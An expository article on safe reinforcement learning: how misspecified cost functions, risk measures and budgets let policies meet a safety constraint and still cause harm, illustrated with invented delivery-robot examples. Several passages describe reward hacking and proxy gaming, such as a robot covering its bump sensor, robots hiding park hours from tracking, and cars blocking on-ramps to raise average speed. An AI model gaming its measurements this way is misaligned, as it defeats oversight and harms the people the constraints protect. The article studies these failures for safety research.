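# Whether satisfying a safety constraint ensures safety when its risk measure is misspecified

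## Safety constraints and what they are made of

A safety constraint is a condition that an automated system must meet while it pursues some other goal. Most such constraints measure harm as a number and set a limit on it. For example, a warehouse robot may be allowed to bump into shelving at most once per shift on average, or a chatbot's answers may have to average below a fixed score on a second model trained to recognise harmful text. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns its policy by trial and error from numerical rewards, often call a policy safe if it stays within its limit, as do many control engineers.

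Meeting a safety constraint guarantees only that one number, computed by a particular formula, is no larger than another. Designers write the constraint to express an intended limit on real harm. If the constraint does not match that limit, it is misspecified, and a policy can meet it with room to spare and still do the harm the designers set out to prevent.

### The constrained Markov decision process

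The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes decisions made step by step: the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a second signal, a cost, and a limit on that cost. The task is to

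maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to ρ(C) ≤ d.

Here R is the total reward over a run, and E[R] is its average over the randomness in the policy and its environment. C is the accumulated cost, c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …. The cost function c assigns each state and action a number that represents harm. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later costs less weight. C varies from run to run, and the risk measure ρ summarizes its distribution as a single number. The budget d is the largest value of ρ(C) that the constraint allows.

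*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines an ordinary decision process and, separately, a "constraint tuple", which in its most common form contains the cost function, its discount factor and the threshold. The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the feasible set, and the best policy is the one in that set with the highest expected reward. A system can also have several constraints. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for constrained problems, pairs each cost function with its own limit.

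This definition ranks feasible policies by reward alone. Keeping ρ far below the budget does not improve a policy's rank, and a feasible policy with higher reward ranks above one with lower reward, however bad its harm is by any measure other than ρ.

Most training methods maximise E[R] − λ(ρ(C) − d), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, rather than searching the feasible set directly. These methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Training alternates between updating the policy to raise reward minus λ times cost and adjusting λ, which rises if the measured cost is above the budget and falls, though never below zero, if the cost is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. Suppose a shortcut brings 10 more reward and 4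 more cost. At λ = 2 the shortcut adds 10 − 8 = 2 to the objective, so the policy moves towards it. At λ = 3 it adds −2, so the policy moves away. Harm affects the objective only through ρ(C), so any harm that ρ(C) leaves out is not penalised, whatever the value of λ.

### Four choices in every constraint

Writing a safety constraint ρ(C) ≤ d requires deciding what counts as cost, which observations to compute it from, how to combine the costs into one number, and how large that number may be.

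The cost function determines which events count as harm, and how heavily. Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, assigns a cost of 1 to each time step in which the robot breaks a constraint and 0 to every other step. A robot slightly over a speed limit therefore incurs the same cost as one moving at three times the limit. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) used tasks from the same benchmark but did not use the 0-or-1 cost during training. It limited the upper tail of the robot's speed instead, so the size of an excess also mattered. Which version is better depends on whether the harm grows with speed. In both versions, a cost based only on speed is the same in an empty corridor as in a crowded one.

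A cost function also depends on the information in its inputs. A bump sensor registers contact with a pedestrian but does not detect when a pedestrian steps into the road to get out of the robot's way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, notes that an accurate observation can still fail to identify the situation, because distinct physical situations can produce the same input. If a harmful situation and a harmless one yield identical readings, every cost function that uses only those readings assigns them the same cost, however carefully its formula is designed. Likewise, a chatbot's cost model that receives only the text of an answer cannot distinguish harmful uses of that answer from harmless ones.

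Each run of a policy has its own cost, but people speak of "the cost" of a policy as if there were only one. This makes the risk measure the choice that outsiders are most likely to miss. Wang and colleagues stress that the form of a constraint matters regardless of how well its numbers are estimated. A policy can meet a limit on the average cost and still break a limit on the probability of an event or a rule that applies to every run.

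The budget is a number set per step, per trip, per vehicle or per year. A cap of 4 per trip permits 4,000 over a thousand trips. Someone has to decide whether that total is acceptable, and the budget they choose is a fixed input to the learning algorithm.

### Means, probabilities, tails and worst cases

Wachi and colleagues found seven common ways of writing a safety constraint in reinforcement learning, which differ mainly in two ways. A limit may apply to a whole run (called a trajectory) or to each step of it, and it may concern an average, a probability, or every possible run.

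The most popular form caps the mean of the accumulated cost, E[C] ≤ d. According to the survey, it is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so methods built for one also work for the other. A similar constraint caps the expected number of steps that the system spends in states listed as unsafe.

A chance constraint caps the probability that harm exceeds a stated level, P(C > b) ≤ δ. The survey uses a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any point in the run. A worst-case limit requires C ≤ d with probability 1, or "almost surely".

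Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk, which are not among the seven, come from finance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms built around them. The 95% VaR of C is the smallest number z such that C is at most z on at least 95% of runs. A VaR limit is equivalent to a chance constraint, since the 95% VaR is at most 10 exactly when C exceeds 10 on no more than 5% of runs.

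Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average cost within the worst 5% of runs. Chow and colleagues use this definition for a confidence level α:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over v of { v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The value of v that achieves the minimum is the VaR. CVaR is therefore the VaR plus the average overshoot beyond it, divided by the probability of the tail. When costs vary continuously, CVaR is the average of all costs at or above the VaR. When individual costs have their own probabilities, as in any finite list of scenarios, the boundary of the worst 5% may fall within the probability of a single cost. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to such cases. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) shows how to calculate CVaR by including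 only the part of that probability that fits inside the tail.

Some of these measures have a fixed order. Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR is never larger than CVaR at the same confidence level. Neither the mean nor the CVaR can exceed the worst case, so a policy with a worst case of at most 10 also meets a limit of 10 on any of the other measures. The mean can be larger or smaller than the VaR.

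Papers sometimes use the name of a risk measure for a different quantity. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, uses "CVaR" for a constraint of the form E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ β. This limits the average excess over a fixed limit across all runs, including the many with no excess. That average is a reasonable quantity to limit, but it differs from the average of the worst 5%, and the two can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

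A per-step limit may require the expected cost at each step to stay under a threshold, or it may require the actual cost to stay under the threshold at every step of every run. Control engineers usually express the second kind through a safe set, the states in which the system must remain. The threshold may change with time, as when the speed limit varies along a road. A per-step limit is not a direct substitute for a limit on the whole run. Over a run of 50 steps, a cap of 1 per step allows a total cost of 50, whereas a cap of 10 on the run allows a cost of 10 in a single step.

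Wachi and colleagues show how to convert a cap on the total cost of every run into a cap on each step by tracking the remaining budget. Without discounting, a robot that has accumulated a cost of 7 against a cap of 10 must keep the cost of its next step to 3 or less. The per-step cap therefore depends on what has already happened in that run and cannot be fixed in advance.

The probability of entering an unsafe area at least once cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside it. A cap of 0.05 on the expected number of steps therefore guarantees that the system enters on at most 5% of runs. But a system can enter on fewer than 5% of runs and still exceed the cap. For example, a robot that enters on 1% of trips and stays for 20 steps each time has an expected count of 0.2, four times the cap. A limit on the count therefore excludes some policies that the same limit on the probability would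 allow, and the survey calls it a "conservative approximation" of the probability limit.

### Three policies for a delivery robot

An invented example shows how much the choice of risk measure can matter when nothing else changes. A company has three candidate policies for a pavement delivery robot, and its cost function scores the harm of each trip correctly. Under Policy 1, the robot scrapes along walls and verges, causing a harm of 4 on every trip. Under Policy 2, it cuts across shop forecourts, and on 10% of trips it knocks something over, causing a harm of 30. Under Policy 3, it crosses roads without waiting, and on 2% of trips it causes a collision with a harm of 100. All other trips under Policies 2 and 3 are harmless.

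| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per trip | 4 always | 30 on 10% of trips, otherwise 0 | 100 on 2% of trips, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Trips with harm above 10 | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 95% VaR | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| Worst trip | 4 | 30 | 100 |

Policy 3 has a CVaR of 40 because collisions account for only 2 of the worst 5 percentage points of trips. The other 3 come from the larger group of harmless trips, so the average is (2 × 100 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 40.

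All three policies satisfy a mean limit of 4, and policy 3 has the lowest mean harm. The rule "harm above 10 on at most 5% of trips" admits policies 1 and 3 but rejects policy 2, whose accidents are milder than policy 3's but more frequent. A CVaR limit of 30 admits policies 1 and 2. A worst-case limit of 10 admits only policy 1.

Training then favours whichever of the remaining policies earns the most reward. A robot that never waits at the kerb is probably quick, so if quick deliveries earn the reward, training under the mean limit or the chance constraint will settle on policy 3. The mean limit would not push training away from policy 3, because the policy's expected cost is half the limit and the multiplier λ can fall to zero. Researchers know this weakness of the mean well. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a limit on expected cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe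 runs, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard approach as neutral towards rare but catastrophic violations.

Small changes to a risk measure can also reverse a ranking. If the company looks at the worst 10% of trips instead of the worst 5%, the CVaR of policy 2 stays at 30 while that of policy 3 drops to 20, so policy 3 now looks safer. The average excess over 10, which Jiang and colleagues limit, is 2 for policy 2 and 1.8 for policy 3, so it also favours policy 3, the policy with the collisions.

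Which of these limits is appropriate depends on what harm means. If it means repair bills paid from a common company fund, the mean is the right measure over thousands of trips, and policy 3 is the cheapest. If a harm of 100 means a person in hospital, the designers very likely intended something closer to the worst-case limit, and the mean limit is misspecified even though every figure in it is correct.

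Measurements on simulated systems show the same kind of disagreement. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the mean, 90% quantile and 99% quantile of safety cost for several training methods on a car-navigation task (a quantile is the VaR at that level). PID-Lagrangian, a variant of Lagrangian training, had a mean cost of 13.72, lower than the 16.65 of a more ordinary Lagrangian method and the 19.88 of the plain baseline. But its 99% quantile was 83, compared with about 64 for the ordinary method and 68 for the baseline. These figures come from data gathered during training, so they do not describe finished policies. Still, someone who compared only the means would have chosen the method with the highest 99% quantile as the safest of the three.

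### Failures that are not misspecification

A policy can do too much harm even under a well-chosen constraint. Three such failures are easy to mistake for a wrong formula, and each has a different remedy.

Training sometimes fails to bring the policy within the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so λ is still low when costs first rise and still high after they have fallen. Their remedy adds terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. The problem persists. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the delayed multiplier penalises too little and then far too much, and policies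 swing between breaking the limit and excessive caution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole training process as a control loop and estimates the disturbances acting on it, but its tests are in simulation. Other violations are expected, because many of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list aim to meet the limit only once training has converged. In all these cases ρ(C) is above d, and an accurate measurement would show it.

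The next difficulty is that ρ(C) has to be estimated from a finite number of runs, and rare harm takes a great many runs to measure. If the company tests policy 3 on 50 trips, the chance of seeing no collision is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it sees none, its estimates of the mean, VaR, CVaR and worst case will all be zero. CVaR is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the far end of the tail, where data are thinnest. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable for this reason.

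Estimates can also be consistently biased. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) studies learned cost estimates that fall below the true cost, so that a policy appears to be within budget when it is over. The study used averages over 1,000 episodes as the true cost. It corrected the estimates by adding an extra cost drawn from a memory component, and recorded markedly fewer violations on simulated navigation tasks.

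The environment may also differ from the one used in training. A robot that learned to brake on dry paving can meet its safety limit there but violate it in the rain. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single training environment with a set of possible ones, each with its own transition probabilities, and requires the policy to meet the limit in the worst of them. This protection does not cover environments outside the set.

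A constraint is misspecified if a policy that meets it can still do more harm than the designers meant to allow, even when the optimiser is exact, the data are unlimited and the deployment environment matches the training environment exactly. These conditions rule out other causes of failure. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between hazards that the cost function omits and hazards that it includes but the system underestimates. They argue that without this distinction, engineers may blame an inaccurate model when the problem is a missing objective, or trust inaccurate predictions because the list of objectives is complete.

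A remedy for one kind of fault does not fix another. Under the mean limit of 4, the company could use a steadier multiplier, run a million test trips and train policy 3 in every kind of weather. It would then know very reliably that average harm is 2 per trip, but the robot would still cause a collision on one trip in fifty.

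## The argument from satisfying a constraint to being safe

People who call a policy safe because it stays within its limit are making a short argument, and they usually leave one premise unstated. In full it runs:

1. Compliance: the policy satisfies the written constraint.
2. Containment: every policy that satisfies the written constraint also respects the intended limit on real harm.
3. Therefore the policy respects the intended limit.

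Let F be the feasible set and S the set of policies that respect the intended limit. Compliance means that the policy is in F, and containment means that F ⊆ S. If both premises are true, the policy is in S, so the conclusion follows.

Tests of compliance do not support containment. A longer test or a narrower confidence interval can make it more certain that the policy belongs to F, but not that F lies within S, because such tests estimate ρ(C) on the assumption that it represents harm. In the delivery-robot example, suppose the designers intended that no trip should cause a harm above 10. Only policy 1 then belongs to S, but all three policies meet the mean limit of 4 and so belong to F. Policies 2 and 3 are counterexamples to containment, and an engineer can find them by comparing the two limits, without running any trips.

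Evidence for containment has to come from the relation between the written formula and real harm. In the simplest case, the written cost c is at least the true cost c* for every state and action. The written total is then at least the true total on every run, so a cap on the mean, VaR, CVaR or worst case of the written total also caps the same measure of the true total. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, call a learned constraint pessimistic where it errs in this direction. A constraint that is pessimistic everywhere accepts only acceptable decisions, but it may also reject many that would have done no harm. For example, a robot that treats every pedestrian as about to step off the kerb will rarely hit anyone, but it will also rarely cross a road. Pessimism about cost also does not correct a badly chosen risk measure or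 a budget that is too large.

Errors in a constraint can make behaviour more cautious or more harmful. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a planner had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving a square workspace. Errors in the estimated distances to the obstacle and the boundary made the planner over-cautious. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of its own motion had an 80% speed error, it reached the goal and broke the constraints on three of five random seeds. Five seeds in one environment cannot establish which kind of error is worse in general, but the results show that knowing a constraint is imperfect is not enough to predict whether it will lead to caution or harm.

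Containment is also more than a designer strictly needs, because a deployed policy only has to lie in S to be safe, however many dangerous policies also satisfy the constraint. If wall-scraping were the fastest way to deliver parcels, training under the mean limit would settle on policy 1, and every trip would stay below 10. That safety would come from the reward, since the constraint also allows policy 3. If the company later gives speed more weight in the reward, training can move to policy 3 while still satisfying the same constraint. Containment would still hold after such a change, whereas evidence about policy 1 would not show that the new policy is safe.

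Checking the chosen policy requires some way to measure the harm it actually causes. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) defines a "feasibility error", the amount by which a solution that satisfies a learned constraint violates the true one. Engineers can measure this error exactly only where they can evaluate the true function without noise. A simulator may allow that for the pressure in a water pipe, but nothing comparable exists for the effect of a chatbot's answer on its reader.

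### How errors in the cost function add up

Suppose the designers chose the right risk measure and budget, and the only fault is that the written cost c differs from the true cost c*. The difference in expected discounted cost is

E[C*] − E[C] = E[ Σ γᵗ (c*(sₜ, aₜ) − c(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

The sum runs over time steps, but it is easier to interpret as a sum over places. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a standard device for this, the occupancy measure μ. For each state and action, μ is the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in that state taking that action. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the expected discounted number of visits to a state and action is its share divided by 1 − γ. Therefore

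E[C*] = E[C] + (average of c* − c under μ) / (1 − γ).

This equation is exact. It weights each error by how often the policy visits the place where the error occurs, and a long horizon multiplies the result. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100. If c is never wrong by more than 0.1, the true cost can exceed the written cost by as much as 10, so a policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 may have a true cost of 35. An engineer who knows the bound of 0.1 can restore containment by lowering the written budget to 15. The same correction works for VaR, CVaR and worst-case limits, because the two totals differ by at most 10 on every run. At γ = 0.999, the same per-step error can add 100, so no positive budget can guarantee a true cost of 25 or less.

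An error bound that holds everywhere is rarely available. Developers who learn a cost model from labelled examples usually know its average error on those examples, but the policy may encounter a different mix of cases. Suppose a cost function is correct on 99% of the training data and too low by 1 on the remaining 1%, so its average error is 0.01. At γ = 0.99, a policy that encounters cases as often as they appear in the data has a true cost only 1 above its written cost. If a policy spends half its time in the 1% where the cost is too low, the average error rises to 0.5 and the gap to 50.

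In general, if the policy visits each state-action pair at most k times as often as it occurs in the data, the policy's average error is at most k times the average absolute error on the data. In the example, k is 50. If the policy enters states that the data never included, no finite k exists, so a small training error does not bound the policy's average error.

A small error at one state can have a large effect if the policy can stay there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for rewards in a model with a valuable goal and a stepping stone on the way to it. The written reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives 5% of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the average reward per step from pursuing the goal is low. Staying at the stepping stone gives 5% at every step,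 so the policy with the highest written reward never leaves. The occupancy equation implies the same for costs, so a hazard that c slightly understates can account for most of the true harm if the policy stays near it.

Optimisation also makes such visits more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that planners tend to favour actions whose outcomes their model predicts too optimistically. Thind and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. In each, an optimiser chose a design that minimised an objective subject to a learned constraint. They added a safety margin to the constraint, sized to cover its error on about 90% of random designs, and it covered 89% to 94% of them. But the designs that the optimiser chose broke the true constraint 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5% of the time, compared with 48.8%, 36.6%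 and 50.7% without any margin, so the margin made very little difference.

In a further study on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the chosen designs. Most of this shortfall came from the optimiser's selection rather than from the learned constraint being weak near its boundary, where optimisers tend to end up. When the researchers compared the chosen designs with random designs equally close to the boundary, the margin covered fewer of the chosen ones in almost every run, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

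A small example from the same paper shows why covering the error on most random designs does little to ensure that an optimised design is safe. A design is a point (u, v), with u and v each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned constraint ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error on 90% of random points and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that maximises both u and v then always chooses u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true constraint because u + v = 1.1.

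Thind and colleagues propose testing the chosen designs directly. They solved 300 fresh problems with each candidate margin and accepted the margin only if at most 19 of the resulting designs broke the true constraint, a threshold that corresponds to a target risk of 12%. They later tested 22 accepted margins on 200 new problems each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. These results support a claim about the designs this solver returns for this mix of problems. They do not establish containment, and a different solver or mix of objectives would require new tests.

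### Limits that move harm elsewhere

A constraint can also increase total harm by shifting activity to a place where nobody counts the harm. Suppose the delivery company's robots can work a total of 10 hours a day, with x hours in a park and y hours on a shopping street. Customers place the most valuable orders first, so each extra hour in either place earns less than the one before, and the daily reward is √x + √y. An hour in the park causes 1 unit of harm and an hour on the street causes 2, so the true harm is x + 2y. The park's visitors complain, so the company adds a safety constraint that allows at most 2 hours a day in the park.

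| Constraint | Park hours | Street hours | Reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 15 |
| Park hours at most 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 18 |
| True harm at most 12 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 12 |

Without a constraint, the robots do best by dividing their time evenly between the park and the street, because the two places earn the same. Under the park limit they spend 8 of their 10 hours on the street, and harm rises from 15 to 18. The policy satisfies its safety constraint but does more harm than the unconstrained policy. Tightening the limit would increase harm further, and a complete ban on park work would send the robots to the street for all 10 hours and raise harm to 20. A limit on the true harm would have put the robots in the park for 8 hours and on the street for 2, with the same reward as under the park limit and a third less harm.

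The result depends on hours moving from the park to the street and on the street being more dangerous. If the city allowed only 5 street hours a day, the robots would work 2 hours in the park and 5 on the street, and harm would fall to 12. If street work caused only half a unit of harm per hour, the park limit would lower total harm from 7.5 to 6. Whether limiting one activity reduces harm therefore depends on how the optimiser uses the freed resources, which the park constraint does not specify.

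*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises continuously with each one. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing together, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot optimises a written objective that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

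If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the floor need not be a disaster, and their main theorem identifies when it is. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for some objectives.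 The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms, one per attribute; raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit; and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

In one illustration, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but optimise only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, true utility rises at first and later drops below its starting value.

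The theorem concerns objectives, but the exchange in its proof also works under a safety constraint. Suppose neither the reward nor the written cost depends on how safe cyclists feel near the robots. Whenever the robots can earn more reward by making cyclists feel less safe, without raising the written cost, the optimiser gains from doing so and the constraint does not prevent it. The danger is smaller where the theorem's assumptions fail. Real training often stops well before a full optimum. Some omitted attributes do not compete with the reward for any resource, and for others the worst outcome is tolerable, such as a scuffed wall.

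Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its present value, so any gain on a suitably written objective is a gain in true utility. This is itself a constraint and would satisfy containment by design, but it requires the robot to leave a large and partly unknown set of things unchanged. In the second, people revise the objective at regular intervals to cover what currently matters most to them. This works only if the robot does not squander resources and changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

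### Goodhart's law and cost functions that correlate with harm

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises these as ranging from harmless drift to optimisation that seeks out the gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure. All four can affect a safety constraint. In the regressional variant, policies that pass a limit on a noisy cost estimate include a disproportionate number whose estimates are too low. In the extremal variant, a cost function fitted to ordinary driving no longer tracks harm at speeds that nobody drove. In the causal variant, a robot covers its own bump sensor, which lowers the recorded cost but leaves the bumps unchanged.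 In the adversarial variant, people with goals of their own may learn what the cost function records and do damage that it doesn't record.

Designers choose a measure because it tracks what they care about in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by defining a correlated proxy as a written reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers, the true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under ordinary driving. A policy that maximised average speed had the automated cars block the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under human-like driving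 to −57,380. If a traffic authority had instead set a constraint that average speed exceed some level, blocking the ramps would have been one way to satisfy it.

The paper also gives a bound on how far a correlated proxy remains trustworthy. Measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let χ² be a number that is zero when the new policy visits the same places as the base policy and grows as the two diverge. Then

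true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a divergence of 2.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. The bound does not cover a policy that visits states the base policy never visited. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and found that it can be arbitrarily bad in those states, because the correlation does not constrain it there. The same mathematics applies to a written cost that correlates with harm.

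Laidlaw and colleagues tested a training method that penalises this divergence. In the traffic simulation, it raised the true score to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy. It also beat the base policy in a simulation of insulin dosing, where unrestrained optimisation of the proxy had been disastrous. The published scores use the best penalty strength for each task, which would have been harder to identify without access to the true reward.

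How badly a measure fails under strong optimisation depends on how large its rare errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as considering only cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the goal stops short of its best value however high the threshold rises, while in the strong form it moves towards its worst value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome worsens as the discrepancy between measure and goal becomes heavier-tailed than the goal itself, because an extreme score then increasingly indicates an extreme error.

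### Constraints compared with penalties

These results concern optimizing a measure as far as possible. Defenders of constraints can reply that a constraint is safer than a penalty because it only requires the measure to reach a fixed level. A fixed penalty subtracts a multiple of the written cost from the reward, so the policy gains from every further reduction in written cost, including reductions that come from exploiting flaws in the cost function. Under a constraint, further reductions bring no gain once the written cost is below the budget.

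Constraints have other advantages over penalties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a stated level is a claim outsiders can check, whereas a developer who lowers a penalty coefficient can pass the change off as routine tuning. Penalties can also miss the desired solution. For example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, gives x = π/6. Minimising cos x + k sin x instead gives π/2 for every k below 1, which exceeds the limit, and 0 for every k above 1, which is needlessly cautious. At k = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no coefficient yields π/6.

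In a classification experiment with a target of 70% for an average predicted probability, none of 20 penalty coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while a Lagrangian method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes. All of this evidence concerns compliance, since it shows that constrained training is better at reaching a specified level. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold.

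The best experimental case for stopping early comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied training against a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. They used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges to measure how optimising an imperfect reward model too far can reduce true quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to continue everyday dialogues, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. As either reward rose, an evaluation score built from other automatic measures first improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues used the turning points as constraint thresholds, so that training would raise each reward only as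 far as it helped, and the evaluation scores improved.

To find the turning points, though, Moskovitz and colleagues had to query the evaluation score repeatedly during training, and a safety engineer may have no equivalent ground truth to check against. The best combination of thresholds also differed from the turning points found for the two rewards separately. They also warn that when a constraint only removes the incentive to increase one reward, that reward may keep rising past its threshold as a side effect of optimising the others.

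Whether the reply holds for a safety constraint depends on whether the policy has budget to spare. In the park example, suppose the robots could keep one hour of park work out of the official count, for instance by working where the tracking signal is weak.

- Under a limit of 6 park hours, the robots want only 5, and the trick gains them nothing.
- A penalty of 0.1 per recorded park hour makes the trick worth 0.1.
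- Under the limit of 2 park hours, the trick allows 3 real hours and raises the reward from 4.24 to 4.38, a gain of about 0.14.

A slack constraint therefore creates no incentive to exploit errors in the cost function, as its defenders claim, but a binding one can create a stronger incentive than a moderate penalty does. The training procedure leads to the same conclusion. Ramirez and colleagues note that each policy update in the Lagrangian method is identical to an update under a penalty whose coefficient is the current multiplier. That coefficient stays above zero only where increasing the reward further would push the measured cost over the limit.

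Thind and colleagues observed the change directly. In their certification study, the learned constraint was binding at 64% of the chosen reactor designs and 70% of the chosen plant designs. In a separate experiment, they added a term that pulled the optimiser towards a fixed point that satisfied the true constraint. As they strengthened the pull, coverage at the chosen designs recovered, reaching 100% in 28 of 30 runs. Enlarging the margin worked less well. A margin sized for 99% of random designs protected the chosen designs for one type of learned constraint, but at objective values 20% to 26% worse. For a neural network, coverage still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

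A slack constraint also offers limited reassurance because, in a convex problem (one with no separate local optima), removing it would leave the best policy unchanged. The constraint is therefore not what keeps that policy safe. It affects behaviour only when it binds, which is also when errors in the cost function become worth exploiting.

Limits on how far a policy may depart from a familiar baseline restrain optimisation as a whole and do not rely on a list of harms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a written reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some written reward leads to better results than the status quo.

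A slack constraint can also become binding because the reward changes. Suppose demand in the park doubles, so that the reward becomes 2√x + √y. Without the limit, the robots would now spend 8 hours in the park and 2 on the street, causing a harm of 12. The previously slack limit of 6 park hours now moves two of those hours to the street, which raises the harm to 14.

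## Limits on average harm

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually limit the mean cost, E[C] ≤ d, because algorithms can handle expected cost in the same way as expected reward. Both are additive, meaning that the expected total for a run is the sum of the expected values at each step, even when one step affects the next. An algorithm therefore does not need to track the cost accumulated so far, as it would under a worst-case limit.

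### What a limit on the mean guarantees

When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean also limits how often a run can be very costly. Suppose a share p of all runs cost at least t. Those runs contribute at least p × t to the mean, and the other runs cannot pull it back down, so p × t can be at most d. This is Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied simulated robots with a harm limit of 25 per run of up to 1,000 steps. If mean harm is within that limit, at most a quarter of runs can reach 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can reach 1,000 or more. These bounds cannot be tightened using the mean alone. For example, a policy that causes harm of 100 on a quarter of runs and none on the rest has a mean of exactly 25. Likewise, the worst tenth of runs can average as much as 250.

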